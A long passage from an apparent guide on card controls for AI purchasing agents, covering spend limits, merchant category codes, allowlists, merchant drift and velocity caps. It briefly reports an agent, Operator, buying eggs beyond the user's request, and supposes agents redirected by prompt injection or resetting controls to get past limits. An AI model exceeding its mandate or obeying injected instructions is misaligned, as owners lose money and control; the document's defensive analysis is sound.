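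Marqeta adds refunds back to the amount a cardholder can spend, up to the original limit, whereas Lithic limits total purchases. If a Marqeta cardholder spends a full $100 daily limit and gets $50 back, they can spend another $50 that day. An agent could therefore buy and return goods repeatedly and make purchases worth far more than $100, but the owner's net spending would never exceed $100, apart from any return costs.

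A reversal cancels all or part of an authorization before the merchant collects the money. Highnote subtracts reversals, but not refunds, from its total. An agent may therefore regain its allowance if it cancels an order before the merchant charges the card, but not if it returns the goods a week later.

Visa and Mastercard generally give merchants 24 hours after a cancellation to send a reversal. Once the issuer matches the reversal to the original payment, Mastercard gives it up to 60 minutes to release the hold. If an agent cancels a $300 hotel booking on a card with a $500 limit, it may have only $200 available until the next day.

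### Worst-case exposure

The owner's largest possible loss depends on the limit and on each of the gaps described above. It is possible to estimate it from the following quantities:

- L: the limit per period
- p: the largest amount the card allows in one authorization
- m: the largest number of approved payments that can be missing from the total when the processor tests another
- W: the number of periods in which the agent spends
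- e: the largest proportion by which a final charge can exceed the approved amount
- F: forced charges and any others that the limit does not test

Consider the last payment that the processor approves in a period. Its amount plus the visible total must be no more than L. The true total is higher because it includes the missing payments. There are at most m of these and none is larger than p, so the agent can spend up to L + mp in one period. Multiplying by W covers several periods, and multiplying by 1 + e covers growth at clearing. The worst case, before any refunds, is therefore:

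Exposure = W × (L + m × p) × (1 + e) + F

For the eight agents, the limit L is $500 and p is $100. When the processor checks the eighth payment, the other seven may be missing, so m is 7. The total authorized in one day can reach $500 + $700 = $1,200. If the agents spend on both sides of a reset and every merchant adds a 20% tip, the owner could pay 2 × $1,200 × 1.2 = $2,880 within minutes. This excludes F, which has no fixed maximum.

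These are unlikely to all happen at once, but the formula helps show which changes reduce the risk most. If the agents take turns and wait 30 seconds between payments, m falls to zero and the worst case drops from $2,880 to $1,200. A rolling window would reduce W to 1 for any burst shorter than a day.

A lifetime limit matters more when a fault goes unnoticed. Over 30 days, the eight agents could spend up to $43,200 under the daily limit alone. Adding a $1,000 lifetime limit, for which W is always 1, lowers that maximum to ($1,000 + $700) × 1.2 = $2,040.

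### Setting a limit without refusing honest purchases

An owner can also work backwards from the loss they are willing to accept. If F is zero and B is the largest acceptable loss, the highest safe limit is:

L = B ÷ (W × (1 + e)) − m × p

Suppose the owner can accept a loss of $1,000, the agent makes one payment at a time, and tips can add 20%. A daily limit that resets at midnight should then be no higher than about $416, while a lifetime limit could be as high as $833. If eight agents each pay $100 at the same time, the formula gives a negative daily limit, which means that no daily limit would keep the loss within $1,000. The owner would have to reduce the size of each payment or the number of simultaneous payments.

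A spend limit low enough to stop an unwanted purchase may be too low for what the agent needs to buy. A $20 limit would have stopped Fowler's egg order, but it could also have blocked an acceptable one, because the first site's $20 minimum plus a delivery fee would have exceeded it. A $35 limit would have left room for delivery but also let the unwanted $31.43 order through, so the amount alone could not separate the two orders.

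For most purchases, the best starting point for a limit is the full checkout price, including tax and delivery, plus a small margin. As a guide to the size of that margin, Mastercard requires its credit card issuers to approve cash machine withdrawals that exceed the stated daily limit by up to $10 or 10%, whichever is greater, to allow for fees and currency conversion. Highnote's *Spend rules* also advises card programmes to allow for cash machine fees when they set a limit. The limit needs no margin for a tip that the merchant adds after approval, because the issuer does not check it against the limit, but the owner should still budget for it.

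Exact-amount rules work best for fixed invoices. They are a poor fit for groceries or foreign purchases, where a small change in price or exchange rate would block the payment. A range is safer for those purchases. If a supplier's bill is usually between $600 and $800, a range would allow normal variation but block a $6,000 bill caused by a misplaced decimal point.

A large limit often means that the agent is using one card for too many kinds of purchases. If an agent spends $30 a day on supplies and $2,000 once a month on equipment, a single card needs a limit of at least $2,000 per authorization, which gives little protection on ordinary days. The owner could instead give the agent a supplies card with a low daily limit and a separate card for each equipment order, with a lifetime limit close to the agreed price.

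The owner can also test a limit before enforcing it. Lithic's shadow mode lets a business see how a rule would have treated real payments without refusing any. A few weeks of results could show whether the limit would block normal purchases, although they might not include rare ones such as an annual renewal.

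## Merchant category codes: restricting the kind of business

A spend limit can't distinguish a $400 flight from a $400 casino deposit, but a category rule can, using the merchant category code (MCC) in the authorization. The rule depends on the code being accurate, and neither the card's owner nor its issuer chooses the code.

### How a merchant gets its code

The international standard ISO 18245 defines the codes. Its current edition, *Retail financial services* (2023), does not require anyone to use them, but card networks require them in their own rules.

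Visa's merchant data manual (2025) defines the MCC as a number describing a merchant's primary business, judged by annual sales. The acquirer assigns the code, and Visa can demand a correction. A merchant with several lines of business can put all its sales under the code for the largest, or use a separate code for each.

Visa gives the example of a website that sells mostly shoes but also some luggage. The site must use the code for shoe shops, 5661, and can also choose to use the luggage code, 5948. An agent whose card is limited to luggage shops might therefore be unable to buy a suitcase from this site, while an agent whose card is limited to shoe shops might be able to buy one.

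Each branch of a chain is coded separately, and a website counts as a branch. A shop qualifies as a supermarket, code 5411, only if perishable food makes up at least 45% of its monthly sales. A chain's city supermarket could meet that test while its largest store, which also sells televisions and garden furniture, does not. A card restricted to code 5411 would work at the first branch but be declined at the second.

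Each acquirer can categorize merchants differently, according to *Merchants Category Codes* from Fiserv, a payment processor. Citi's *Merchant Category Codes* says that some card brands don't recognize every code, and that brands often add, drop or change codes. For example, Marqeta told its customers to expect new Visa codes from 17 April 2026. An owner who lists categories by number therefore has to keep the list up to date.

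### How finely the codes divide commerce

The codes are most precise for travel. Many airlines, car rental companies and hotel chains have their own code. For example, United Airlines' code is 3000, Hertz's is 3357 and Premier Inn's is 3811. An owner could use these codes to limit a card to one airline.

Retail codes are much broader. Code 5999, for miscellaneous specialty shops, covers sellers of party supplies, picture frames, fireworks and gravestones, as well as gun shops where the law doesn't require a separate code. Since May 2025, Visa has told acquirers to use 5723 for firearms merchants in California, Colorado and New York. An owner who blocks only 5723 may leave the card usable at gun shops in other states. Blocking 5999 as well would stop the agent from buying from unrelated shops under that code, such as those that sell picture frames.

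The same product can also be sold under many codes. An agent's laptop purchase could be coded 5732 at an electronics shop, 5045 at a distributor that supplies businesses, 5300 at a wholesale club or 5262 at an online marketplace. A card for computer equipment might have to allow all four, and the last two cover almost any other product as well. Direct marketing codes describe only how a merchant sells, whether through catalogues, mailings or phone calls, and Visa says these merchants can sell any type of product or service.

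### Allowed lists and blocked lists

Stripe lets a business list the merchant categories it allows, in which case Stripe refuses all others, or the ones it blocks, in which case Stripe permits all others, subject to the card's remaining rules. Wise, a payments company that also issues cards, describes the same choice in *Configure authorisation rules*.

At Marqeta, a rule makes an exception to the card programme's default, so the same rule can have opposite effects. In Marqeta's example, a rule for hotels permits them if the programme refuses every merchant by default, and blocks them if it accepts every merchant. A business that gets the default wrong could give its agent a card that is blocked at the hotels it is supposed to book but accepted everywhere else.

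If a code is new or unexpected, an allowed list refuses the payment, which may delay a legitimate purchase, while a blocked list approves it. An allowed list is usually safer for an agent with a defined job, because the owner can name the few kinds of business the job requires but can't foresee every mistaken purchase. A blocked list is more practical for a general shopping agent.

A list of allowed categories can still be too broad. Stripe's *Issuing merchant categories* says that businesses without a specific category are labelled "miscellaneous". An owner who allows that label to fix one refused purchase also allows purchases from an unknown mix of other sellers.

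### Testing the travel card

Stripe gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose card works only at airlines and hotels, and says the agent should not be able to pay restaurants or retail stores. Visa's rules for assigning merchant category codes show how well this restriction would work.

| Purchase | Code the issuer should receive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from an airline's own site | The airline's code, or 4511 if it has none | Approved |
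| Room for the wrong week | The hotel's code | Approved |
| Duty-free perfume on the aircraft | The airline's code | Approved |
| Holiday cottage for a week | 7011, the general lodging code | Approved |
| Package from a travel agency that takes the payment itself | 4722 | Refused |
| Long-distance train ticket | 4112 | Refused |
| Flowers from a separate shop in the hotel | 5992 | Refused |

These results assume that the card's "airlines" and "hotels" categories include both general and brand codes, so an owner should check that they do. Marqeta's hotel rule uses only the general code, 7011. Visa reserves that code for lodging without a code of its own, so the rule would not cover Premier Inn or Hyatt Place, which have their own codes. An allowed list with only 7011 would refuse both chains, and a blocked list with only 7011 would let them through.

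Ready-made groups of codes can have gaps too. The airline group in *MCC Mapping for Merchant Category Controls*, a guide from the company card provider Float, covers codes 3000 to 3302, the general airline code 4511 and the airport code 4582. Visa's list gives China Southern Airlines the code 3308, which is outside that group. If Float applies its published range exactly, a card limited to the airline group would refuse a China Southern ticket.

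The codes for the hotel's bar and gift shop are harder to predict. One passage in Visa's manual requires a separate code for a business on shared premises if it has any of a different name, a distinct area or a separate till, while another requires one only if it has all three. A bar with its own area but no separate till could therefore fall under the hotel's code or its own. If a guest charges drinks or gifts to the room and pays at checkout, the issuer will probably see one payment to a hotel. The travel card would approve it, even though Stripe's example is meant to exclude restaurants and shops.

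### Marketplaces and payment intermediaries

A category rule is weaker on a marketplace because one code can cover many unrelated sellers. Visa lets an online marketplace with several lines of goods use code 5262, and the marketplace can send its own name without the seller's. An owner who allows 5262 so that an agent can buy printer paper also lets the agent buy anything else on the site.

Some sites sell their own stock alongside other sellers'. Visa classifies each transaction separately, according to the site's role in that sale. An agent's card could therefore work for one item and fail for another on the same site, with nothing on the page to explain why.

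A grocery-only card could not have blocked Fowler's unwanted egg order without also blocking Instacart orders that Fowler wanted. The card would have approved the eggs if Instacart's payments carried the supermarket code, and refused every Instacart order if they carried the marketplace code.

Payment facilitators, which handle card payments for other merchants but sell nothing themselves, should cause less trouble. Visa requires them to assess each merchant and assign the code that fits its business, so a florist that takes payments through a facilitator should still appear as a florist. But the issuer depends on the facilitator's judgement as well as the acquirer's, and a facilitator that signs up many small sellers has many chances to assign the wrong code.

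When an agent adds money to a stored-value account, the merchant category code describes the top-up, and the card's rules don't apply to what the agent later buys with the balance. Visa makes an exception for gambling wallets, whose top-ups must carry the gambling code.

### When the code is wrong

A code can be wrong from the start or become wrong as a business changes. Visa gives the example of a beauty salon that opens a spa at the back of the shop and eventually earns more from the spa, so the salon code no longer describes its main business. Visa "strongly recommends" periodic reviews of merchants' codes, but every issuer receives the old code until someone does a review.

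In the terms for its card controls, Visa (2026) warns that the controls "will not work correctly" if required data in the transaction message is missing, inconsistent or inaccurate. The controls also cover only payments processed through VisaNet. Customers agree that Visa is not liable if a control fails to block or allow a payment as they intended.

Companies write such terms to limit their liability, so the warning is weak evidence of how often codes are wrong. But it does mean that if a miscoded merchant gets past a category rule, the card's owner can't expect Visa to cover the loss.

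A business can reduce the risk by having its live approval server compare the code with the merchant's name. A payment to "Riverside Casino" under a restaurant code might warrant a refusal or a human check. But the name can also mislead. In an example from Visa's manual, a restaurant called Ship Chandler must add the word "Restaurant" to the name on the payment.

### What gambling blocks show

People have used category rules on their own cards for years, most visibly to stop themselves gambling. *Unique Position*, a study of gambling blocks at UK banks, explains that the blocks identify gambling by its category code, 7995. Monzo and Starling introduced the blocks in 2018, and about 18 banks now offer one.

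Gambling is relatively easy to block by category code because Visa requires any merchant that takes bets online to use 7995 for all its online transactions, even if gambling is not its main business. Few other products have a requirement like this. However, some US lottery and gambling payments use 7800, 7801 or 7802, so Wise's sample rule, which covers only 7995, would not block them.

A bank can enforce a category rule at scale. SBC News' *GambleAware urges UK Finance to get strict on gambling blockers* (2020) reported an estimate of 390,000 to 585,000 blocked transactions a month among customers using one bank's gambling blocker. The estimate doesn't measure how much less those customers gambled, because someone whose card is refused can try again or pay another way.

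Category blocks also let some payments through. *Everything You Need to Know About Bank Gambling Blocks*, by the UK gambling support charity GamCare, says that banks can't block an operator that uses a non-gambling code, a lottery ticket bought with groceries, or cash withdrawn to gamble. The causes are, respectively, a wrong code, a seller with mixed goods and a change of payment method.

Few people switch on gambling blocks. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had each spent at least £150 on gambling within 30 days. Two groups received different messages in the bank's app about its gambling block and spending limit, and a control group received none. Although 64% of recipients opened their message, only 1.1% of one group and 0.8% of the other set up a block or limit, compared with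 1.0% of the control group.

Over the next 11 weeks, weekly gambling deposits fell by 1.2% in one message group and 3.0% in the other, relative to the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial tested the messages, so it can't establish how well a block works once someone turns it on.

Evidence on that question is mixed. The Behavioural Insights Team cites systematic reviews that found no strong evidence that deposit limits alone reduce harm. It also cites a survey in which 80% of people who used gambling management tools said they had cut back. People who choose these tools may already intend to gamble less, so the survey can't separate the tools' effect from their users' motivation. The team also notes that some people get around the restrictions with other accounts or payment methods.

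### What audits of government purchase cards show

Official purchase cards are closer to an agent's card, because an employer sets the rules and an employee spends the money. US federal agencies can block merchant categories on their employees' work cards.

*Purchase Cards*, from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, drew on audits at the Defense Department and four civilian agencies. The auditors found weak controls and numerous purchases of personal items, including jewellery. A category block could stop an employee from buying a necklace at a jeweller, but not from buying the same one at a wholesale club.

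GAO's later report *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) tested controls on a statistical sample of transactions and searched the wider data for examples of fraud and abuse. The search could show that abuse occurred but not how common it was, because GAO chose examples that looked suspicious.

*Government Purchase Cards*, a later GAO review, found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases, then capped at $3,500 in most cases, though it did find weaknesses in documentation. Since 2008, federal officials had introduced training, monitoring tools and guidance on keeping records of purchase requests. Any of these could have contributed to the improvement, so it can't be credited to category blocks.

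The audits therefore don't show how many bad purchases the blocks prevented. Two members of Congress, Ernst and Comer, have asked GAO how often agencies' cards are used at merchants in high-risk categories, including dating services. That count would come closer to an answer, but it would still miss personal purchases from ordinary shops, because the merchant code doesn't reveal them.

### What carries over to agents

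Merchant category codes have the same gaps for agents as for people, because the issuer receives the same code whoever enters the card number. If a gambling site can get past a block by using another code, so can any other seller that the owner wants an agent to avoid. A code also applies to the seller rather than the item, so it can't stop an agent from buying one kind of item from a seller of many, just as it can't stop a person from buying a lottery ticket with groceries.

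The low uptake may also carry over to agent cards. Danske Bank's customers had to contact staff to set a block or limit, which the Behavioural Insights Team considers a likely barrier. A business that creates agent cards through software can add a category list in the same command, which takes less effort. It may still leave the list out, so a provider could help by asking for one whenever someone creates an agent card.

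Delays in lifting a block suit people better than agents. A person with a gambling block may badly want to get around it, and a delay gives the craving time to fade. Money and Mental Health, a UK charity, found that five of the eight firms then offering blocks made customers wait before gambling again after switching the block off. An agent has no such craving, so withholding permission to change the list is more useful.

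After a refusal, an agent could still try any other payment method it has, especially if its instructions tell it to complete the purchase. A category rule on a new card would not apply to cards already saved at a shop, as Fowler's were, so the owner needs to prevent the agent from using those.

The number of blocked gambling payments is also a poor guide to how often a category rule would help an agent's owner. People with gambling blocks may repeatedly try to make the payments that the blocks forbid, whereas a travel-booking agent is unlikely to try to pay a casino or a clothes shop unless it malfunctions or someone manipulates it. Its more ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong dates or the wrong airport, involve businesses that the card must allow, so a category rule would not prevent them.

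### Which errors a category rule catches, and what refusals cost

A category rule works best against purchases far from the agent's job. If a prompt injection causes a travel-booking agent to buy cryptocurrency or send a money transfer, the payment should carry code 6051, 6012 or 4829, and Stripe's travel card would refuse it. Visa requires merchants that sell cryptocurrency or money orders to use the designated code for those sales, even if they are a sideline. Blocking these payments is valuable because the owner may struggle to recover money in those forms.

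Gift card purchases are harder to block by category. Visa reserves code 6540 for non-financial merchants whose primary business is selling or reloading stored-value cards. A gift card bought at a supermarket would probably be processed under the supermarket's code, so an agent restricted to grocery merchants could buy one without breaking its category rule.

A merchant category rule can't detect a purchase of the wrong item at a permitted merchant or a switch to another seller with the same code. It also doesn't limit the size or number of purchases, so it needs a spend limit as well.

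A tighter list refuses more legitimate purchases. Suppose the travel card refuses four legitimate bookings a month because they go through travel agencies, and each takes $15 of staff time to fix. The rule costs $720 a year, plus any fare increases while someone sorts out the payment. An owner might accept that to prevent one $2,000 purchase outside travel each year, but probably not to prevent a $100 one.

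The owner can reduce this problem without allowing every category. With Stripe's category spend limits, a business could allow travel agencies but cap each payment to them at $300, while leaving a higher limit for airlines and hotels. The four bookings would go through if each cost less than $300, and any mistaken payment to a travel agency would be capped at the same amount.

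## Merchant allowlists and merchant drift

A category rule that lets an agent pay one hotel also lets it pay every other hotel with the same code. A merchant allowlist is narrower because the card works only at the merchants on the list. For agents, its main purpose is to prevent merchant drift, in which an agent switches from the intended seller to another.

### Kinds of merchant drift

A company might approve a renewal with a named supplier and leave the payment to its agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that if the agent accepts a cheaper quote from a different seller, the payment can be within the card's spending limit but not covered by the approval.

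Suppose the company approved $1,200 for a software subscription, and the agent buys a competing product for $950. The company may have chosen its supplier for security or contract terms, or because its data is already there. If the card has a $1,200 lifetime limit, the purchase also leaves only $250, so the issuer will decline the original supplier's renewal charge.

In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of chief financial officers reported requiring two approvals or a callback to confirm outgoing payments. If an agent changes supplier after those checks, it pays a company that nobody has checked.

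The renewal is an example of the first of these four kinds of drift:

- A cheaper rival: the agent chooses a competing seller in good faith.
- A reseller or marketplace listing: the agent finds the right product but buys it from a different seller, which may change the warranty or the right to return it.
- An impostor: the agent pays a fraudulent shop that poses as a genuine one.
- Another line of business: the agent moves to a seller in a different trade, such as a travel-booking agent that pays a clothes shop.

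Whether a change of seller counts as drift depends on what the owner asked for. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest eggs and named no seller, so its move from one grocery site to another was within his request. Operator did exceed the request by buying the eggs.

Impostors may become a bigger problem as more agents shop. Visa warns that fraudsters can build counterfeit shops to deceive shopping agents. Such a shop may look legitimate, pass automated security checks and offer prices far below market, which would attract an agent looking for the best deal. Once the agent pays, the fraudster can also steal the card details and use them elsewhere.

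### How an allowlist recognises a merchant

An agent finds an online seller by its web address, but the issuer doesn't normally receive that address. An allowlist therefore has to recognise the seller by its merchant ID, name or entry in a supplier database. In Stripe's authorization data, the web address comes from requests for 3-D Secure, an extra identity check at some online checkouts.

Merchant IDs are the most precise of these, but each acquirer assigns its own, so two acquirers could give the same ID to different merchants. Mastercard's rule avoids this confusion by also requiring the acquirer's ID. The rule also has a setting that turns a list of permitted merchants into a list of forbidden ones. A trial payment to an unlisted merchant would show whether the setting is correct.

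Some cards can't have a list of merchant IDs. Stripe's merchant ID controls were still in private preview in May 2026, so a business had to request access. Highnote says only some merchants send a merchant ID, and a list of IDs can't recognise a merchant that doesn't send one.

Names are easier for people to read and check. Mastercard has a separate rule for merchant names, and Lithic's *Class MerchantLockParameters* describes a rule that accepts either an ID or a descriptor (the merchant's name as it appears on the payment).

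However, the same name can appear in several forms. Visa allows 25 characters for a merchant's name and requires acquirers to abbreviate longer ones. Its manual lists both "NY Home Hardware Distr." and "New York Home Hdw Distr." as acceptable versions of New York Home Hardware Distributors. A rule that lists only one could block the other.

A merchant can also add an order number after its name, and an airline must include the ticket number, so a rule that compared the whole field would refuse every new airline ticket. Comparing only the first few letters would fix this but approve more merchants that aren't on the list. For example, a rule that accepts any name beginning with "Acme" would approve both Acme Supplies and an unrelated Acme Jewellery.

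A supplier database can save the owner from having to find these details. Visa's Supplier Validation service lets a business look up a trusted supplier and retrieve its acquirer ID and merchant ID for use in a card rule. Visa says the database matches the suppliers buyers intend to pay against Visa's own network data.

A merchant lookup can return the wrong company. Visa's related service for matching suppliers compares details such as name and address, then ranks the results by how many details match. Two branches of one company, or two companies with similar names, might both rank highly. A person should confirm the match before adding the merchant to a card's allowlist, especially if the agent supplied the search terms.

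Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls* describes how the owner can search for a brand such as Uber and restrict the card to it, without handling merchant IDs. This should reduce the owner's work, but the rule depends on Airwallex assigning each payment to the right brand.

### When an "allow" rule is only an exception

Allowing one merchant doesn't necessarily block the others. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Merchant ID Control Design*, a card processor's guide, says that allowing a merchant ID on an account overrides the account's category rules for that merchant. If those rules already permit hotels, adding one hotel's ID changes nothing, and the agent can still book any other hotel.

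To restrict the card to one hotel, the owner would have to refuse the hotel category with an ordinary rule and then allow that hotel's merchant ID. The rule has to be an ordinary one because SoFi Tech Solutions also keeps a category blocklist, which allowing a merchant ID does not override.

Exceptions are still useful. If a travel card blocks travel agencies, the owner could add the ID of the one agency the company trusts without allowing the whole category.

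### Exact matching and leading zeros

Marqeta approves a merchant ID only if it exactly matches one on the list. It doesn't add or remove zeros or reformat either value. Some acquirers add leading zeros to fill the available space and others don't, so an ID listed in one form won't match the same ID sent in the other.

In Marqeta's example, one merchant takes Mastercard payments through two acquirers. Its ID could arrive as 1234567890 from one and 000001234567890 from the other. If the owner lists only the shorter form, Marqeta won't recognise the merchant when the longer form arrives, even though the agent is paying the right company.

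Marqeta advises businesses to copy the merchant ID from a real payment's data and to list every form of it they have seen. A business that keeps its list in a spreadsheet should store the IDs as text, because storing them as numbers removes the leading zeros.

Listing every form of a supplier's ID that the business has seen may still leave some out. If a supplier uses a second form for 5% of payments, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that it won't appear in the first 20 purchases. A card could therefore work for months at a supplier and then fail there.

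A business with its own live approval server could strip leading zeros before comparing merchant IDs. It should also check the acquirer's ID, because an ID with leading zeros and the same ID without them could belong to different merchants at different acquirers. If the network omits the acquirer's ID, the server could compare the merchant's name and city instead.

### Merchants that change acquirer or have many IDs

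Acquirers assign merchant IDs, so a merchant that changes acquirer will probably receive a new one. The shop's name, website and products can stay the same, so the agent cannot anticipate the problem. An allowlist with only the old ID will block the next payment. If the payment is for a subscription, the owner may not find out until the service stops.

Merchant IDs can also change for smaller reasons. SoFi Tech Solutions says they often change when a merchant replaces its card readers. An agent that only buys online should encounter this less often than an employee with a company card, but the allowlist still needs regular maintenance.

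A refusal can also cause the drift that the allowlist is meant to prevent. If a payment to the right supplier fails and the agent has been told to complete the order, it may look for another supplier. The allowlist will block that payment too, unless the agent has another way to pay. The agent's instructions should therefore require it to report a refused payment instead of changing supplier.

An allowlist may need many merchant IDs to cover one chain. According to SoFi Tech Solutions, a merchant ID belongs to a single point of sale, such as a shop or website, and a rule must contain the full ID, without wildcards. Cross River's *Authorization controls* likewise describes its merchant ID rule as a way to target specific locations. A company that wants its agent to order for collection from any of a chain's 200 shops might have to list 200 IDs and add another whenever a shop opens.

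A name or brand rule is more practical for a chain, but Visa lets each branch add its city or shop number to the name, so the rule has to allow for different endings. The rule also covers franchises, which use the chain's name but belong to separate companies. The owner wants this for most purchases, but a name rule can't distinguish one franchisee from another.

### Many sellers behind one intermediary

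An intermediary can make many sellers look like one merchant. Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024) explains that a marketplace, not its sellers, has the contract with the acquirer. The marketplace also processes the purchase and issues the receipt in its own name.

Visa gives the example of Corriedale's, a fictional marketplace for sheep farmers, which has several hundred sellers and lets customers buy from more than one in a single payment. If the marketplace uses one merchant ID and doesn't add the seller's name to its own, an agent's owner who allowlists Corriedale's to permit one seller permits all of them.

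SoFi Tech Solutions, by contrast, says that a website selling third-party goods will use a different merchant ID for each vendor, and cites an Amazon transaction as an example. If so, an allowlist could distinguish the sellers, but the owner would need to know each vendor's ID. Practice probably varies between sites, so it is worth buying from two of a marketplace's sellers and comparing the IDs before relying on an allowlist there.

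Some sites that look like marketplaces don't handle payments. In another of Visa's fictional examples, sellers on a site for vintage car parts arrange their own card payments. Each seller should appear as a separate merchant, so adding one to an allowlist would not allow the others. An agent browsing the two sites might notice little difference.

Payment facilitators are easier to deal with because their sellers are still merchants themselves. Visa lets a facilitator send the seller's name alone or put its own name first, separated by an asterisk. A florist might appear as "Rose Lane Flowers" or "Payco*Rose Lane Flowers". Allowing every name that begins with "Payco" would admit every seller whose payments carry that prefix.

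Services that pay invoices by card can create the same risk. Visa has a category for providers that let a business pay suppliers who don't accept cards. According to Visa, the provider contracts with the acquirer, and the supplier does not. The merchant ID may therefore identify only the provider, and an agent could send money to the wrong supplier through a provider on the allowlist. The payment's name field would help, because Visa requires it to include both the provider's name and the supplier's.

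A marketplace number could also help to identify marketplace payments. Peach Payments, a payment company, says that registered marketplaces must include this eight-digit number in every transaction. A rule could then send those purchases for human review. Marqeta's merchant rules can't use this number because they accept only a merchant ID, a category code or a group of category codes.

### Refusing the right seller or accepting the wrong one

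An allowlist can block a legitimate seller or approve the wrong one. A wrongly blocked payment is usually obvious because the order fails. This takes up staff time and may delay the purchase, but the owner still has the money. A payment to the wrong seller looks like a normal payment to an approved merchant, so the owner may not notice until the goods fail to arrive or someone checks the receipt.

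If the allowlist wrongly refuses two payments a month, and each costs $15 of staff time, as on the travel card, the refusals cost $360 a year. The owner could avoid most of them by matching names loosely or allowing a whole marketplace. But if the looser rule let through one wrong $800 order a year that the owner couldn't reverse, it would cost more than it saved.

Strict matching therefore suits large payments to a few regular suppliers, where each mistake is expensive and the list is short. Looser matching is more reasonable for small purchases, if a spend limit also applies.

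The quickest way to correct a refusal is to copy the merchant ID from the refused payment onto the allowlist, but this would approve the wrong seller if the refusal was correct. An impostor's payment would carry a familiar name and a new ID, much like a payment from a genuine supplier that had changed acquirer. The owner should first confirm the change with the supplier, using contact details from an earlier invoice rather than from the website the agent used.

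An allowlist gives some protection even after an agent has entered its card details on a fake site, because the issuer will refuse the card at merchants that aren't on the list. The owner should still cancel the card, because a fraudster could use it at the listed merchants. The risk is greater if the list includes a large marketplace that sells many kinds of goods.

### How each control handles merchant drift

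The table assumes that the merchant's category code is accurate and that the allowlist refuses every merchant not on it.

| Kind of drift | MCC rule | Merchant allowlist | Spend limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper rival in the same trade | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| Reseller that takes its own payments | Approves if its category is allowed | Refuses | Approves if the price is within the limit |
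| Different seller on an allowed marketplace | Approves if the marketplace's category is allowed | Approves if the sellers share an ID or name | Approves if the price is within the limit |
| Impostor that takes its own payments | Approves if its category is allowed | Refuses, unless a loose name rule matches | Approves if the price is within the limit |
| Seller in another line of business | Refuses if its category is not allowed | Refuses | Approves if the price is within the limit |

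A spend limit is the weakest of the three against drift because cheaper sellers are most likely to attract an agent. An exact-amount rule or a range with a minimum does better. If the company in the renewal example had allowed only payments of $1,200, the issuer would have refused the $950 purchase. The rule would also block a purchase at a counterfeit shop's bargain price, but not a purchase from the wrong seller for exactly $1,200.

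An allowlist takes more work to maintain than a category rule and adds little if the only concern is a move to another trade. It is most useful against rivals, resellers and impostors in the same trade as the approved seller. None of the three controls reliably stops an agent from choosing the wrong seller within an allowed marketplace, so the owner needs a check on the basket before payment to prevent that.

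The owner can also limit when an agent can pay an approved merchant. Marqeta lets a business set start and end dates for a merchant rule, so an agent could pay a supplier during the renewal month but not afterwards. A separate limit can cap how much the agent spends at that merchant.

### Agents that look for new sellers

An allowlist works badly when the agent's task is to find sellers the owner doesn't know about. If a company asks its agent to find a cheaper source of packaging, the card will decline payments to every new supplier the agent finds.

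Adding each merchant beforehand is slow because there is no general directory of merchant IDs. SoFi Tech Solutions tells customers to build their own lists by asking merchants for their IDs or collecting them from earlier payments. It provides a merchant's ID only after checking the merchant rules, so a business can't use that ID to approve the payment in progress. Unless the business gets the ID another way, its first payment to a new merchant will fail, and the price may have changed by the next attempt.

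A live approval server can avoid this by checking names instead of IDs. In Stripe's Acme Supplies example, the card's note reads "supplier_acme", so the server needs a record linking that note to the seller's name. Once a person has approved the new seller, the business can create that record before the agent pays. The server may still refuse the first payment if the name arrives in an unexpected form, since two seconds is not enough time to ask someone.

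Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the seller. If it takes $15 of staff time to check a supplier that saves $10 an order, the company loses $5 on a single order but is $5 ahead after two. Reviews would use up most or all of the savings if the agent buys once from each of many sellers, but they could easily be worthwhile if it is looking for a long-term supplier.

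The agent could search freely, but the owner would have to approve the seller before the agent received a single-use card or a token tied to that seller, as with the Link wallet. The agent in the renewal example could then still report the $950 quote, and the company could decide whether to switch.

If the purchases are too small to justify individual approval, the owner could use two cards. One would have an allowlist and a limit high enough for regular suppliers. The other would work at any seller in the relevant categories but have low limits, such as $60 per authorization and $300 over its lifetime. If the agent makes one payment at a time and final charges can be up to 20% higher than the approved amounts, it could lose at most $360 on unfamiliar sellers, apart from any forced charges.

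## Velocity caps and retry loops

An allowlist, a category rule and a per-authorization limit each check one payment at a time. If an agent orders the same $80 toner cartridge from an approved supplier twenty times, every order can pass all three checks. A monthly spend limit might not stop the orders until the agent had used up the month's money. A velocity cap limits the number of payments in a period, so it can stop the orders much sooner.

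### What a velocity cap counts

A velocity cap has four settings. For example, an owner might allow three payments (the count) in any 60 minutes (the window) on one card (the scope) at office supply shops (the filter). Lithic can filter by merchant category, country or how the merchant received the card number. The cap doesn't count or block payments outside the filter.

The scope of a velocity cap matters most when a business has several agents. Suppose each of ten agents has a card, and the business sets a cap of three payments an hour. If the cap applies to each card, the ten agents can make 30 payments an hour. If it applies to the whole account, they can make only three, and one agent can use all three and block the other nine. Marqeta applies both its velocity caps and its spend limits to users, so a second card doesn't give an agent a second allowance.

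The available time windows also vary. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls* lists calendar windows of a day or longer, which are too slow to interrupt a fast loop, and two "cooldown" windows of a minute and an hour. With a count limit of one and the hourly cooldown, the cardholder has to wait an hour between payments. Removing and reattaching a control resets its count, so an agent with permission to do this could get around the limit.

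Processors also decide which events count toward a velocity cap. Marqeta excludes declined authorizations and merchants' card verification checks. It counts payments that the merchant later refunds, so a cap would eventually stop the cycle of buying and returning goods that Marqeta's spend limits allow.

### What a count adds to a limit on money

On a card with an $80 limit per authorization and a $1,000 monthly limit, a faulty agent that buys an $80 item every minute can make 12 purchases, worth $960, in about 12 minutes. If the owner adds a cap of three payments in any hour, the agent can spend only $240 in the first hour and needs just over three hours to reach $960.

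The final total is the same in both cases. The cap only gives the owner more time to notice, so it does little without an alert. If nobody checks for ten hours and the card has no limit over a longer period, the agent can make 30 payments totaling $2,400.

An hourly spend limit of $240 would set the same maximum spend but allow many more orders of cheap items. An agent could place 60 orders of $4 each under that limit, and the staff time needed to sort out 60 parcels could easily be worth more than the goods. The velocity cap would stop the agent after three orders, totaling $12.

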